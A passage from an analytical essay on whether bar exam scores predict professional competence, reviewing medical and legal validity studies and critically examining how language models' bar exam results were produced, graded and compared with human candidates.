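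The recent evidence on deaths is more precise. Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, studied 150,907 patients treated by 1,744 doctors in 170 Pennsylvania hospitals for heart attacks, heart failure, pneumonia, stroke or chronic lung disease. They compared deaths in hospital with the doctors' scores on the three-part US medical licensing exam. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 6% lower odds of death, and the data were compatible with a reduction of 1% to 11%. Since 2.7% of the patients died, a 6% reduction means between one and two fewer deaths per 1,000 patients.

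Abulela and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and other illnesses, and for how many patients each doctor and hospital treated. They had no data on the doctors' years in practice, staffing per patient or nurses' qualifications. If high scorers tend to work in better-staffed hospitals, some of the benefit is due to staffing. But the researchers expect range restriction to have weakened the link, because the lowest scorers never got a licence.

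*Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) compared doctors within the same hospital to control for differences between hospitals. The study covered 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors and 455,120 hospital stays by patients on Medicare, the US public insurance for older people. Patients of doctors in the top quarter on the certification exam were 8% less likely to die within seven days, and 3.5% less likely to die within 30 days, than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter.

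None of these researchers could assign doctors to pass or fail at random, so other explanations remain possible. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* makes this point about another study by Norcini and colleagues, which found that patients of foreign medical graduates in the United States died more often if the doctor had scored badly a decade earlier. That study treats the finding as support for the exam without directly discussing whether the link is causal. Wenghofer and Boulet also note that comparisons of countries with and without medical licensing exams have found few differences in pat
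outcomes.

### Why the links look stronger in medicine

Part of the contrast with law comes from how researchers report their results. A 6% reduction in the odds of death sounds more impressive than a rise of 0.2 points on a five-point scale. But in Abulela and colleagues' data, exam scores alone explained no more than about 1% of the variation in patients' risk of dying, a correlation of at most about 0.1. The highest figure in Nevada was 12%. The comparison is rough, because a patient's death depends mostly on the illness, while a rating sums up a lawyer's work over many cases. Still, the comparison suggests that the medical link seems strong because deaths matter so much and researchers have measured the link precisely, not because the correlation is high.

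Medical researchers can precisely measure the correlation between exam scores and job performance because they have data on so many patients. No comparable dataset shows whether lawyers' contracts held up or their advice was sound, and much of that information is confidential. Lawyers' results are also harder to interpret, because one side usually loses a lawsuit, sometimes despite excellent work by its lawyer.

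The Canadian studies can also match particular skills to particular outcomes. Patients of doctors with high communication scores were more likely to keep taking their blood pressure drugs. Patients with badly controlled asthma were less likely to go to an emergency room if their doctor had scored well on clinical decisions, but no other exam score predicted this. If general ability or a privileged background explained all the correlations, we would expect every score to predict every outcome to some extent. The match isn't perfect, and it is easy to find a pattern sensible after seeing it. Even so, it is better evidence that the exams measure something relevant than a single overall correlation would be.

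The organisations that run the exams have also produced much of this research. Abulela and colleagues worked at the National Board of Medical Examiners, which has a stake in the exam they studied. The Medical Council of Canada helped pay for the studies of its own exams, and Boulet had been its interim director of assessment. Exam organisations have more reason to look for favourable outcomes than unfavourable ones, though this doesn't make the results wrong.

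### What the exam is compared with

Kane objects that a correlation between exam scores and job performance leaves open whether the measure of performance is valid. This objection applies to medicine as well as law. For example, referrals for breast screening are a good measure only if the screening helps the women who get it, and ratings are a good measure only if raters can recognise good work.

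The study by Gray and colleagues shows how serious this problem can be. It included both exam scores and the ratings that hospitals gave these doctors at the end of their training. Doctors with high ratings did no better than doctors with low ones on any outcome, including patient deaths. Checking the exam against the ratings would therefore have meant judging it by a measure that predicted deaths less well than the exam did. Lawyers' supervisors may be better judges than the doctors' trainers were, but nobody has checked the Nevada ratings against what happened to clients. A low correlation between those ratings and exam scores could result from flaws in the exam, the ratings or both.

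Kane's objection is weaker when the outcome is death, because no further study is needed to show that patients want to avoid it. Researchers still have to show that the doctor influenced the outcome, and in Pennsylvania differences between doctors accounted for only about 5% of the variation in the risk of death, compared with 12% for differences between hospitals. The closest equivalents in law would be concrete harms, such as a claim lost because the lawyer missed a deadline. Disciplinary records include only some of these harms.

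### Weak evidence or a weak link?

A low correlation tells us little if the study is small or its measurements are poor, because the true link could be absent or quite strong. To show that a link is weak, a study has to be precise enough to rule out a strong one. Abulela and colleagues come close to doing this for licensed doctors, at least for their patients' deaths in hospital.

The legal studies provide weak evidence of a link between the bar exam and performance in practice. Most of their results show a link in the same direction, but flaws in their samples and measures leave its size and cause uncertain. The low correlations therefore don't prove that the exam is irrelevant to practice, but its defenders can't assume that better data would show a strong link.

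## How language models' bar exam results are produced and scored

The human scores in these studies came from official exams with trained graders, but language models' scores come from researchers and companies, who choose the questions, the instructions and usually the graders. We need to check whether the marks are fair (the scoring inference) and whether the model would do as well on different questions (generalization) before asking how its score relates to legal work.

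### How GPT-4 scored 297

The best-known result began as a draft paper in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. Katz, Bommarito and colleagues published the final version, *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, in 2024. They assembled a complete UBE from two sources. The multiple-choice questions came from a full-length practice exam of official NCBE questions, and the six essay questions and two performance tasks came from the July 2022 exam, the latest available.

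GPT-4 answered an average of 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly over repeated runs, compared with about 68% for human candidates. It did worst in civil procedure (61%) and best in contracts (88%).

Two of the authors, a law professor and a licensed attorney, graded the written answers. They compared them with good answers by real candidates, which state bars publish, and agreed on a mark out of six for each. They also showed samples to colleagues, whose marks were as high or higher. GPT-4 made some clear mistakes. For example, it had trouble working out who should receive the assets of an invalid trust. Its marks still averaged 4.2, and the total came out as follows:

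| Part | Result | UBE points |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (MBE) | 75.7% correct | 157 of 200 |
| Essays (MEE) | 4.2 out of 6 | 84 of 120 |
| Performance tasks (MPT) | 4.2 out of 6 | 56 of 80 |
| Total | | 297 of 400 |

GPT-4's written points are consistent with a simple proportion, since 4.2 is 70% of 6 and it received 70% of the points. NCBE instead rescales human candidates' written marks to have about the same average and spread as MBE scores, so a candidate's points depend on how well everyone else wrote.

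Suppose a state's candidates average 140 on the MBE with a standard deviation of 15, and their written marks have a standard deviation of 0.8. A written mark of 4.2 is then worth about 153 of the 200 written points if their average written mark is 3.5, but about 136 if it is 4.4. The proportional method gives 140 in both cases. Nobody graded GPT-4's answers alongside those of a real group of candidates, so we don't know which figure is closer to the score it would have received.

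Katz and colleagues also changed the task by giving GPT-4 one part of each essay question at a time, because it wrote more detailed answers that way. Human candidates see all the parts at once. The researchers split up the performance tasks too, which removed some of the work of planning a complete document. They had an interest in the result, since two of the four worked for Casetext, whose assistant CoCounsel ran on GPT-4.

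### The claim about the top 10%

OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed the bar exam with a score "around the top 10% of test takers". In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) looked for the source of this figure. OpenAI's technical report explains the percentiles for other exams but not for the bar exam, and the National Conference of Bar Examiners does not publish percentiles for the Uniform Bar Exam. The closest thing to a source was a footnote in Katz and colleagues' draft, which mentioned a percentile chart that put GPT-4 close to the 90th percentile. According to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), the chart came from the February 2019 Illinois bar exam.

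February candidates, most of whom are retaking the exam, are a weak comparison group. In Illinois, the median score was equivalent to about 264 on the UBE in February, compared with 282 in July. Martínez therefore compared GPT-4 with three stronger groups. The table shows the percentage of each group that GPT-4 outscored.

| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written parts |
|---|---|---|---|
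| February candidates, Illinois | about 90% | about 95% | about 69% |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68% | 86% | 48% |
| First-time candidates, national estimate | 62% | 79% | 42% |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45% | 69% | 15% |

The July comparison uses another Illinois chart, and the last two rows are calculations. First-time candidates average 143.8 on the MBE. Martínez assumed the same average for the written half, which gives 287.6 for the whole exam, and worked out the spread of scores from New York's pass rate. OpenAI had reported a total of 298, which is one point more than Katz and colleagues' final figure and 10.4 points above that average. NCBE reported a standard deviation of about 34 for July 2025. With that spread, a score of 298 is 0.3 standard deviations above the average, which on a bell curve is higher than 62% of candidates.

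For the last row, Martínez removed everyone below 270, the most common passing score. This lowers GPT-4 to the 48th percentile according to the article's abstract but to the 45th according to its table, and repeating the calculation supports the table. The 15% for the written parts is probably slightly too low, because Martínez removed everyone with a written score below 135, and a candidate can pass with less than that by doing well on the MBE.

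Katz and Bommarito told Reuters that they stood by the 90th percentile and considered it conservative. They said they had thrown out GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the pandemic, which may have harmed law students' learning. Neither point answers the objection to using February candidates. OpenAI declined to comment on Martínez's findings, according to Tech Brew's *Can GPT-4 do as well on the bar exam as OpenAI claims?*

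### How far to trust the marks

The percentile for the written parts is very sensitive to the grading. Martínez calculates that if GPT-4's written score were nine points lower, or about a quarter of a mark per answer, it would outscore fewer than 5% of those who passed.

Official graders use a detailed marking guide for each question. Before they start, they train together and grade 30 anonymous sample essays until their marks agree. Martínez points out that Katz et al. report no marking guide or similar training, and that they knew which answers came from GPT-4, although the colleagues who checked samples did not. It is also unclear what marks the "good" answers had received, so matching one doesn't correspond to any particular score.

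GPT-4's pass is much more reliable than its percentile. With 157 points from the MBE, GPT-4 needed 116 of the 200 written points to reach 273, the highest passing score in any UBE state at the time. By Katz and colleagues' method, that requires an average mark of about 3.5, below the 4.2 GPT-4 received. Martínez agrees that the essay marks would have to be very wrong to turn the pass into a fail.

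Martínez also repeated the multiple-choice test 50 times and got almost the same average, 75.6%. But the score changed with the instructions. GPT-4 got 70.9% right when it was only asked to answer the question, and 79.5% when it was given detailed instructions and several worked examples. On the MBE's scale these results are about 150 and 164, or the 64th and 87th percentiles among first-time candidates. There is no official wording for a model's instructions, so a tester could honestly report either score, though publishing only the best of several amounts to retaking the exam and keeping the highest score.

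### Multiple-choice results since GPT-4

Newer models do much better than GPT-4 on the MBE. In a test Descrybe published in March 2026, ChatGPT 5.2 answered 187 of 200 questions correctly, Gemini 3 Pro 184 and Claude Opus 4.5 177, compared with about 151 for GPT-4 in Katz and colleagues' test. Descrybe's own system answered all 200 correctly. Descrybe is a vendor comparing its product with competitors', but counting correct answers leaves little room for favouritism because each question has an official answer. Descrybe's scores for the quality of the reasoning are less certain because another AI model assigned them.

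The MBE is half of the UBE, so a system can't pass on its MBE score alone. With the maximum 200 MBE points, however, it would need only 70 of the 200 written points to reach a passing score of 270.

Some questions on Japan's multiple-choice bar exam ask candidates to judge three statements and answer with a string of digits such as 212, where 1 means correct and 2 means incorrect. Earlier researchers had split these questions into separate true-or-false items. In *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination*, Shin (2026) kept the original format and the official points. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 67 out of 175 on the 2024 exam, below the passing score of 93.

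Shin then trained the model further on questions from the previous five years' exams and had it check each answer before submitting it. This version averaged 94.7 over three runs, passed every time, and met the minimum scores for constitutional, civil and criminal law. When Shin instead trained GPT-4.1 on 2,770 true-or-false items, it scored only 64 without the checking step and about 81 with it, evidently because the ability to judge single statements didn't carry over to the real questions.

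The pass is narrow. Shin tried nine set-ups on the 2024 exam, and only this one averaged above the passing score. The result would be more convincing if Shin had chosen the set-up using older exams and tested only that one on the 2024 questions. The title is too broad, because Japanese candidates also have to take a written exam.

### Written answers graded by people

*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* by Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) found that three models did badly on Japan's written bar exam. Each model answered 21 questions from the 2021 to 2023 exams under three sets of instructions, and experts from a university law faculty graded the 189 answers. The average score was 25.6 out of 100, barely above the 25 a candidate needs to avoid failing outright. The highest average for any model and set of instructions was 37.1, by Claude 3 Opus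 when it was given the relevant statutes.

About two-thirds of the references that o3, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus made to past court decisions were false, but these models were already old when the results appeared. Only one expert graded each subject, so we can't tell how much the marks depend on the grader.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) describes the most carefully controlled test, which took place in Thailand in early 2026. Three bar examiners each wrote a new business law question. Eight models and 42 people preparing for the bar exam answered all three. The researchers copied the models' answers into the same booklets that the human candidates used, and the examiners graded them without knowing that models were taking part.

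The usual passing score for three questions is 15 out of 30. Akarajaradwong and colleagues write that two of the eight models passed, but their table shows three: Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 20 points each, and GPT-5.4 Pro with 16. The third pass raises the models' pass rate from 25% to 37.5%, about the same as the human candidates' 36% (15 of 42). The best human candidate scored 21.

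Three questions are too few to show how the models would do on others, and the real Thai exam has 40. On a question about partnerships, Gemini got 9 out of 10 and GPT-5.4 Pro got 2, but GPT-5.4 Pro did better than Gemini on both of the other questions. A different choice of questions could easily have reversed their order.

The three examiners also disagreed when they graded the same 15 answers. Three of the answers reached the right conclusion about a company director's powers but didn't cite the decisive section of the law. One examiner gave these 1, 1 and 2 out of 10, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8. The official grading rules don't cover such answers. GPT-5.4 Pro passed by a single point, so one stricter examiner could have failed it.

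The clearest failure was on the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Candidates must already be qualified lawyers with at least five years' experience. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) report how three models did on the 2025 exam. Each model had to write a judgment in a new case, and the official jury graded the results.

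GPT-4.1 scored 37 out of 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 30, and the Polish model Bielik 8, all below the passing score of 50. The models' judgments looked convincing at first glance, even to the jury, but the jury then found errors serious enough to disqualify all three models regardless of their scores.

Legal restrictions on releasing the questions ruled out blind grading, so the jury knew that AI had written the answers. Its members said this made no difference because the AI's judgments were so much worse than the human ones. They may be right, but biased graders would probably believe the same thing. This exam is also harder than a bar exam in some ways, so failing it doesn't show that the models would fail a bar exam.

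### Models as graders

Karp and colleagues then gave the same three judgments to GPT-4o to grade, along with the official criteria and the correct legal analysis. GPT-4o gave them 88, 90 and 85 points, all high passes, although the jury had failed all three. It gave each of them 28 out of 30 for the use of legal provisions, where the jury had given every model 0.

This is a problem for the largest set of recent results, which were graded only by AI. Pires, Bonás and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models a test called *Magis-Bench*, made up of 74 written questions from eight Brazilian exams for new judges. Four AI models graded the answers using the official marking guides. Gemini 3 Pro came first with an average of 6.97 out of 10. Seven of the nine authors worked for Maritaca AI, a company whose best model came eighth.

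The four graders agreed almost perfectly on the ranking. They also gave an average of 9.96 to answers by a model that had seen the marking guides, so they can at least recognise an answer that contains everything in the guide. Pires and colleagues acknowledge that graders who agree can still be wrong, and that these graders may reward formal language or miss subtle legal errors, so they recommend having human graders check a sample.

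The Thai study shows that agreement among AI graders can hide a real dispute among human examiners. Akarajaradwong and colleagues had 26 models grade the same 15 answers as the three examiners. On the answers where the examiners disagreed about how to apply the rules, 22 of the models gave marks in or near the range of the two lenient examiners, and none consistently matched the strict one.

Pires and colleagues cite evidence more favourable to AI graders, an earlier test on Brazil's bar exam in which an AI grader's marks correlated strongly with those of human experts. However, a grader can rank answers correctly and still mark them all too high. This has little effect on comparisons between models, but it can lift a failing model above the pass mark.

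### Questions the model may have seen

A model's training data may include past exam questions and their answers, a problem testers call contamination. This can happen without cheating, since past questions are often public. Human candidates also practise on past questions, but their exam then has new ones, while testers often give models the old ones. If a human candidate gets the exam questions in advance, examiners have good reason to cancel the result, because right answers no longer show that the candidate knows the rest of the syllabus.

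Suppose a model can answer 70% of unfamiliar questions and has memorised the answers to 40 of the 200 in a test. It will get those 40 right, plus 112 of the other 160, for a score of 76%. The extra six points are no evidence of how it would do on a new exam.

OpenAI checked each test question against GPT-4's training data and reported finding none of them there. Outsiders can't repeat the check, and a search for copied text could miss a study guide that discusses the same question in different words. Descrybe acknowledges that it can't rule out contamination for any of the systems it tested, including its own. Contamination may be a bigger problem for Descrybe's results than for Katz and colleagues', because Descrybe used an NCBE practice exam that had been on sale for years.

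New questions avoid the problem, and the Polish exam allows a comparison between old and new ones. Karp and colleagues built a system to search legal texts and adjusted it using exams from earlier years. With this system, GPT-4.1 answered 88.4% of the old multiple-choice questions correctly, but 74% of the new ones in 2025. Without any search, GPT-4.1's score fell less, from 77.9% to 72%.

Memorised questions or a harder exam could each explain some of the drop, and the examiners told the team that the difficulty had changed. The larger fall with the search system suggests that the team had also fitted it too closely to the old exams. With only 50 new questions, luck alone could easily move a score by six points in either direction.

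### Which results would count as a pass

None of these results comes from an official sitting of the bar exam. The table shows how closely each test resembled one.

| Test | Questions | Graders | Result under official rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, whole UBE (Katz and colleagues) | Practice exam and July 2022 exam | Answer key and two of the authors | Very probably a pass, but the score is an estimate |
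| Four systems, MBE (Descrybe, a vendor) | Practice exam | Answer key | High marks on half an exam |
| GPT-4.1 with extra training, Japanese multiple choice (Shin) | 2024 exam | Answer key | Narrow pass on this part |
| Three models, Japanese written exam (Choi and colleagues) | 2021 to 2023 exams | Law faculty experts | Mostly poor marks, but unofficial |
| Eight models, Thai essays (Akarajaradwong and colleagues) | New | Bar examiners, blind | Three passes on a short mock exam |
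| Three models, Polish judgments (Karp and colleagues) | New | Official jury, not blind | Three fails |
| 23 models, Brazilian judicial exams (Pires and colleagues) | 2023 to 2025 exams | Four AI models | Estimates only |

The scoring inference is strongest for multiple-choice questions, which are marked against official answers. The main doubt there is whether the model has seen the questions before. For written answers, the inference is strongest in the Thai and Polish tests, where people who grade such exams professionally marked the answers. The two tests produced different results, but they used different exams, and the Thai test used newer models.

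Generalizing from any of these results is harder to defend. The multiple-choice tests have enough questions for a fairly stable score, but most of them may have been in the models' training data. The Thai and Polish written questions were new, but one test had only three questions and the other a single case.

These models all predate the leading ones of December 2026, so the low marks don't show what current systems can do. Only the 2023 test in the table covers every part of a bar exam, and the researchers who ran it graded the written half themselves.

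## Whether the same score means the same thing for a model and a person

Suppose a language model takes the official bar exam with human candidates and scores 280. The questions are new and the graders don't know which answers came from a machine, which would remove most doubts about scoring and generalization. A law graduate in the same sitting also scores 280 and gets a licence once she has met the other conditions. Why should the court treat the model's score differently?

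### The parity argument

The case for treating the two scores alike runs as follows:

1. Courts accept a bar exam pass as evidence that a person is competent to practise.
2. Evidence should count equally, whoever produces it.
3. So a model's pass is equally good evidence that the model is competent to practise.

A headline such as Cyprus Mail's *Bar exam score shows AI can keep up with ‘human lawyers’* makes sense only if the same score means roughly the same thing for a model and a person, though hardly anyone states this assumption. The argument appeals to fairness, since a court that asks more of a machine than of a person with the same score looks prejudiced, or keen to protect lawyers' incomes.

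The premise about courts leaves out that the pass they accept comes from a law graduate who has also met their other conditions. A candidate who passes is much less likely to be competent if few in the group were competent to begin with. The legal scholar Keith Swisher, who expects AI to do most legal work eventually, writes in *The Right to (Human) Counsel* that the system for regulating lawyers also assumes that humans will practise law. A defender of parity could reply that courts might learn how many models are competent, and that a pass should then add as much evidence for a model as for a person. That reply depends on the premise about equal evidence.

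Equal scores don't always support equal conclusions, though treating equal evidence equally is hard to dispute as a rule against prejudice. Say two pupils in London get the top grade in French, and one of them grew up in Lyon. Both can speak French. The other pupil's grade also suggests that she works hard and picks up languages quickly, but his doesn't, because he grew up speaking French. Drawing different conclusions isn't unfair to either pupil, because we ask of both how else they might have got the grade.

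No More Marking's *What is the right way of assessing AI?* makes a similar point about cheating. Examiners disqualify a candidate who saw the exam paper the night before, even if every answer is right, because a score matters for what people can infer from it.

A model's pass therefore counts for as much as a person's only if the exam measures the same abilities in both.

### Equal scores by different routes

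Testers call this condition measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, give the standard definition:

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

Here X is the score, ξ is the ability the test is supposed to measure, g is the group a candidate belongs to, and F is the distribution of scores. The equation means that candidates with the same ability have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to.

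To check this, testers often model each question separately:

score on the question = α + λ × ability + error

α reflects how easy the question is, and λ, called the loading, reflects how strongly the answers depend on the ability. If either differs between models and people, the same score can stand for different levels of ability.

A hypothetical exam has 50 questions that only require candidates to remember a rule and 50 that require them to apply one to awkward facts.

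| | Recall questions | Application questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law graduate | 35 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 70 |
| Model | 49 of 50 | 21 of 50 | 70 |

A client whose problem has awkward facts will get the right answer 70% of the time from the graduate and 42% of the time from the model. If recall and application go together in graduates, a graduate who could apply the law only 42% of the time would score about 42 in total, not 70. The same total score therefore doesn't indicate the same ability to apply the law in a model as in a graduate. A real model might have a very different balance of recall and application, and might apply the law better than the graduate, but we couldn't tell from the total.

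Testers can look for such differences one question at a time. A question shows differential item functioning when candidates from two groups have different chances of answering it correctly, despite doing equally well on the rest of the test. For example, a maths question written in difficult English may be harder for second-language speakers than for native speakers who are equally good at maths.

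Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, used this method to compare people with AI. They gave a high school chemistry test to six chatbots, 20 times each, and compared the results with those of 931 students. The overall averages were close, but the averages on single questions were not:

| Question about | Students | Chatbots |
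|---|---|---|
| Change of mass in a reaction | 48% | 98% |
| Concentration after several steps | 43% | 92% |
| Incomplete diagrams of a solution | 92% | 48% |
| Volumes of gases | 78% | 37% |
| Average of all 22 questions | 71% | 76% |

The researchers then compared chatbots and students of similar overall ability. Their preferred method flagged 10 of the 22 chemistry questions and 10 of the 40 questions in a university entrance exam. To check for false alarms, they replaced the chatbots with random groups of students 50 times. In these checks, the method flagged none of the entrance exam questions, but it fairly often flagged three chemistry questions, including one of the ten it had flagged for chatbots.

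Chemistry specialists found that the chatbots avoided some of the students' usual misconceptions but had more trouble with diagrams and implied meaning. In one question about gases, for example, candidates are told that the volumes were measured under the same conditions and have to work out what that implies.

These results come from only six models, and the newer ones did much better than the older ones, so some of the differences may be between generations of chatbots. The results also don't show which bar exam questions would follow the same pattern. Researchers could find out by running the same analysis on the MBE, since tens of thousands of people take it every July.

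A model can also fail a question for a reason that would hardly affect a person. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) reports a physics question that 87% of students answered correctly and GPT-5.2 got wrong in 97% of its runs. The cause was a quirk in the English translation, so the failure is weak evidence of the model's ability in physics.

This matters for the passing score too, which rests on panellists' estimates of how hard people would find the questions. Language models are a poor guide to that difficulty. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) found that ten models systematically underestimated it for 1,031 questions from a national exam in Brazil. If models and people find different questions hard, a score of 270 may mark the boundary of safe practice only for people.

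### What a human pass brings with it

When a person passes the bar exam, a court can reasonably guess that they have abilities the exam doesn't test, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed this pattern in 1904. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that a single common factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores across a set of varied tests.

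Joan's abilities also go together because of how she acquired them. She learned the rules by reading long judgments for three years, so she can probably read a client's file. She has spent her life talking to people who leave things out, which has given her some practice in asking for missing facts. When she can't remember an appeal deadline, she usually notices and can look it up before advising anyone.

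There seem to be no published figures on how strongly these abilities correlate in law graduates, and some graduates who pass the exam never ask the right question. But courts have long experience with people like Joan, and supervisors and clients notice many of the graduates who have one ability without the other.

A model learns to recall legal rules by training on a huge amount of text, which doesn't require it to have questioned a client or noticed a gap in its own knowledge. It may be able to do both, and may also read a long file faster and more accurately than Joan, but its exam score is little evidence either way. The files in the performance tasks contain every fact that candidates need, so a model that never asks for more loses no marks. The multiple-choice part doesn't penalise overconfidence either, because a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank one, so candidates do best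 to guess.

Some results suggest that models can do well on multiple-choice questions without being as good at legal writing. In Poland, GPT-4.1 did much better on the multiple-choice questions than on its written judgment. Karp and colleagues describe an earlier study of Brazil's bar exam with a similar result. Models got through the 80 multiple-choice questions but did badly at drafting a legal petition, and legal specialists judged their drafts incomplete, incoherent or procedurally deficient. Martínez drew the same conclusion from GPT-4's essay marks, saying in the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4’s Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* that language models by themselves struggle with tasks that "more closely resemble what a lawyer does on a daily basis".

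All of these models are old. The newer models in the Thai study passed the written questions about as often as the human candidates did, so the gap may be closing. To establish that a gap exists, researchers would also need to know how people with the same multiple-choice marks do on the written tasks.

*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), a more recent study from outside law, found that no single scale of ability could fit both models and people. Most people score almost perfectly on certain abstract puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. With four separate scales, the study's statistical model was much better at predicting scores that had not been used to fit it.

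By the end of August 2026, the best AI models had outscored every group of people on the scale for scientific knowledge and reasoning. On one set of science questions, the best model scored 94.6% and experts in the subject scored 81.2%. But on the scale for long, multi-step tasks, the best models were only just reaching the level of skilled generalists, a group below the experts. We would expect a person who knew more science than the experts to beat a skilled generalist at long tasks too.

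The evidence for this contrast is thin. The researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-takers and benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks), and very few human scores on long tasks. They also assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. In four of their ten runs, the best models came close to overtaking every human group on long tasks as well.

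### Remembering rules against the clock

Closed-book recall under time pressure is hard for people but easy for models. In Bloomberg Tax, Merritt and Bilek questioned whether anyone writes well with only 30 minutes to absorb a page of dense facts, recall the rules and compose an answer. ChatGPT could do the same task in less than a minute.

Lawyers can normally look up a rule before they advise a client, and they rarely have to solve a problem in one minute and 48 seconds, the average time allowed for an MBE question. A model's advantages in speed and memory therefore matter much more on the exam than they would in practice. ChatGPT 5.2 would rank above all 16 of Foster's "super lawyers" by MBE score, but the lawyers' scores reflect how long ago they last revised more than how well they practise.

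Good recall has some value in practice. A lawyer who has forgotten that a rule exists won't think to look it up, so a model that knows the whole syllabus has an advantage there. For people, though, memorising the syllabus is most of the work of preparing for the exam. A model that can memorise the syllabus easily can score high even if it is mediocre at the skills that matter more to clients.

### Critics of human tests for AI

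The best-known early criticism was AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, published in 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. In it, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that OpenAI's exam results showed very little about the model's ability to do professional work. They first asked whether GPT-4 had memorised test questions. On a site for programming contests, it had solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. Narayanan and Kapoor tried problems from different weeks of 2021 and found that its success stopped with those from early September, the month its training data ended.

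The bar exam was less open to this objection, as they acknowledged in a note, because the essay questions and performance tasks given to GPT-4 came from July 2022, after that cutoff. Their deeper objection was that a model that has seen many similar questions can get by with shallower reasoning than a person needs. As evidence that small changes could confuse a model, they cited a business school question that ChatGPT got wrong after someone altered a few details. But a reader who tried it on GPT-4 reported that it answered correctly every time, and models have improved a great deal since then.

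Their other argument has held up better because it doesn't depend on how well models reason. They wrote that professional exams give too much weight to subject knowledge, "precisely the thing that language models are good at", and too little to practical skills.

Sühr and colleagues compared giving a human test to a language model with putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, which may produce a number even though the robot has no pulse. In their main example, they gave GPT-4 a personality questionnaire 100 times. A trait called open-mindedness explained 36% of the variation in 470 people's answers to a statement about being inventive (a loading of 0.60), but about 6% of the variation in GPT-4's answers (a loading of 0.25).

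This example is limited evidence because the human figure reflects differences between 470 people, while GPT-4's reflects random variation between runs of the same model. If one person filled in the questionnaire 100 times, the answers probably wouldn't reproduce the human pattern either. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating one model as a population is debatable.

Other studies avoid this problem by comparing what models report about themselves with what they do. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, treated each model as an individual and compared its scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality with its behaviour in realistic tasks. According to Sühr and colleagues, the models' rankings on the tests and in the tasks did not match well enough to support using the tests on models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals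 a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which three models tended to agree with both statements and their opposites. Their answers could still look reliable by the usual measure, so consistent results from a model don't show that a test measures the same thing in models as in people.

The case against giving models personality tests applies only partly to the bar exam. Nobody knows whether a model has a trait like open-mindedness, but a question about when a contract is binding has a correct answer, and a model that keeps answering such questions correctly knows some contract law in any sense that matters to a client. The heart monitor comparison is too strong as an objection to the claim that a model knows basic law. It applies much better to the inference that a model with a high score would be careful or would admit what it doesn't know.

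Sühr and colleagues name bar exam results as a source of misplaced trust in AI, and give the example of three lawyers whom a federal judge in Wyoming punished for citing fake cases generated by AI. The example shows that lawyers can trust AI too much, but Sühr and colleagues offer no evidence that an exam score was the reason.

The problem extends to tests designed for AI. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 research articles on language model benchmarks to see how well each benchmark's tasks matched the ability it was meant to measure. They concluded that the field needs better practices and published a checklist for developers.

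### The case for a general ability

The best reason to take a model's exam score seriously is that models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. According to Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations*, the median correlation between models' rankings on two benchmarks is 0.73. The median is 0.79 when the benchmarks are in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 when they are in different categories.

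Krakauer found that a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation in 19 models' scores on five tests of general knowledge, maths, programming and science, compared with the usual 40–60% in people. Larger samples give lower figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and a study that Krakauer cites found 66% for 591 models. If models differ mainly in one general ability, a high bar exam score is good evidence that a model will do well at many other tasks, perhaps including legal work.

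Models also vary much more than bar candidates, almost all of whom have finished law school. ChatGPT's first version fell short of a pass, while the current one gets over 90% of the multiple-choice questions right. A narrow range of scores lowers a correlation, so a wider range should raise it. If the underlying link were equally strong, a correlation of 0.20 among lawyers would become about 0.52 in a group whose scores were spread three times as widely. A bar exam score might therefore predict legal performance better across models than across lawyers.

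Epoch AI's 0.73 is a correlation between tests, so it isn't comparable with the highest Nevada correlation of 0.35, which involves ratings at work. The human equivalent, the correlation between law school grades and bar exam scores in New York, isn't much lower at 0.63.

The correlations between benchmarks may also reflect the steady improvement of AI over time. Among children aged five to twelve, shoe size correlates strongly with reading ability because older children have bigger feet and read better, but shoe size doesn't help identify the best reader in a class of ten-year-olds. Epoch AI warns that benchmark scores will correlate highly across models from many years because new models beat old ones at almost everything. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found that the dominant factor in one large set of benchmark results seemed to be a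 proxy for model size.

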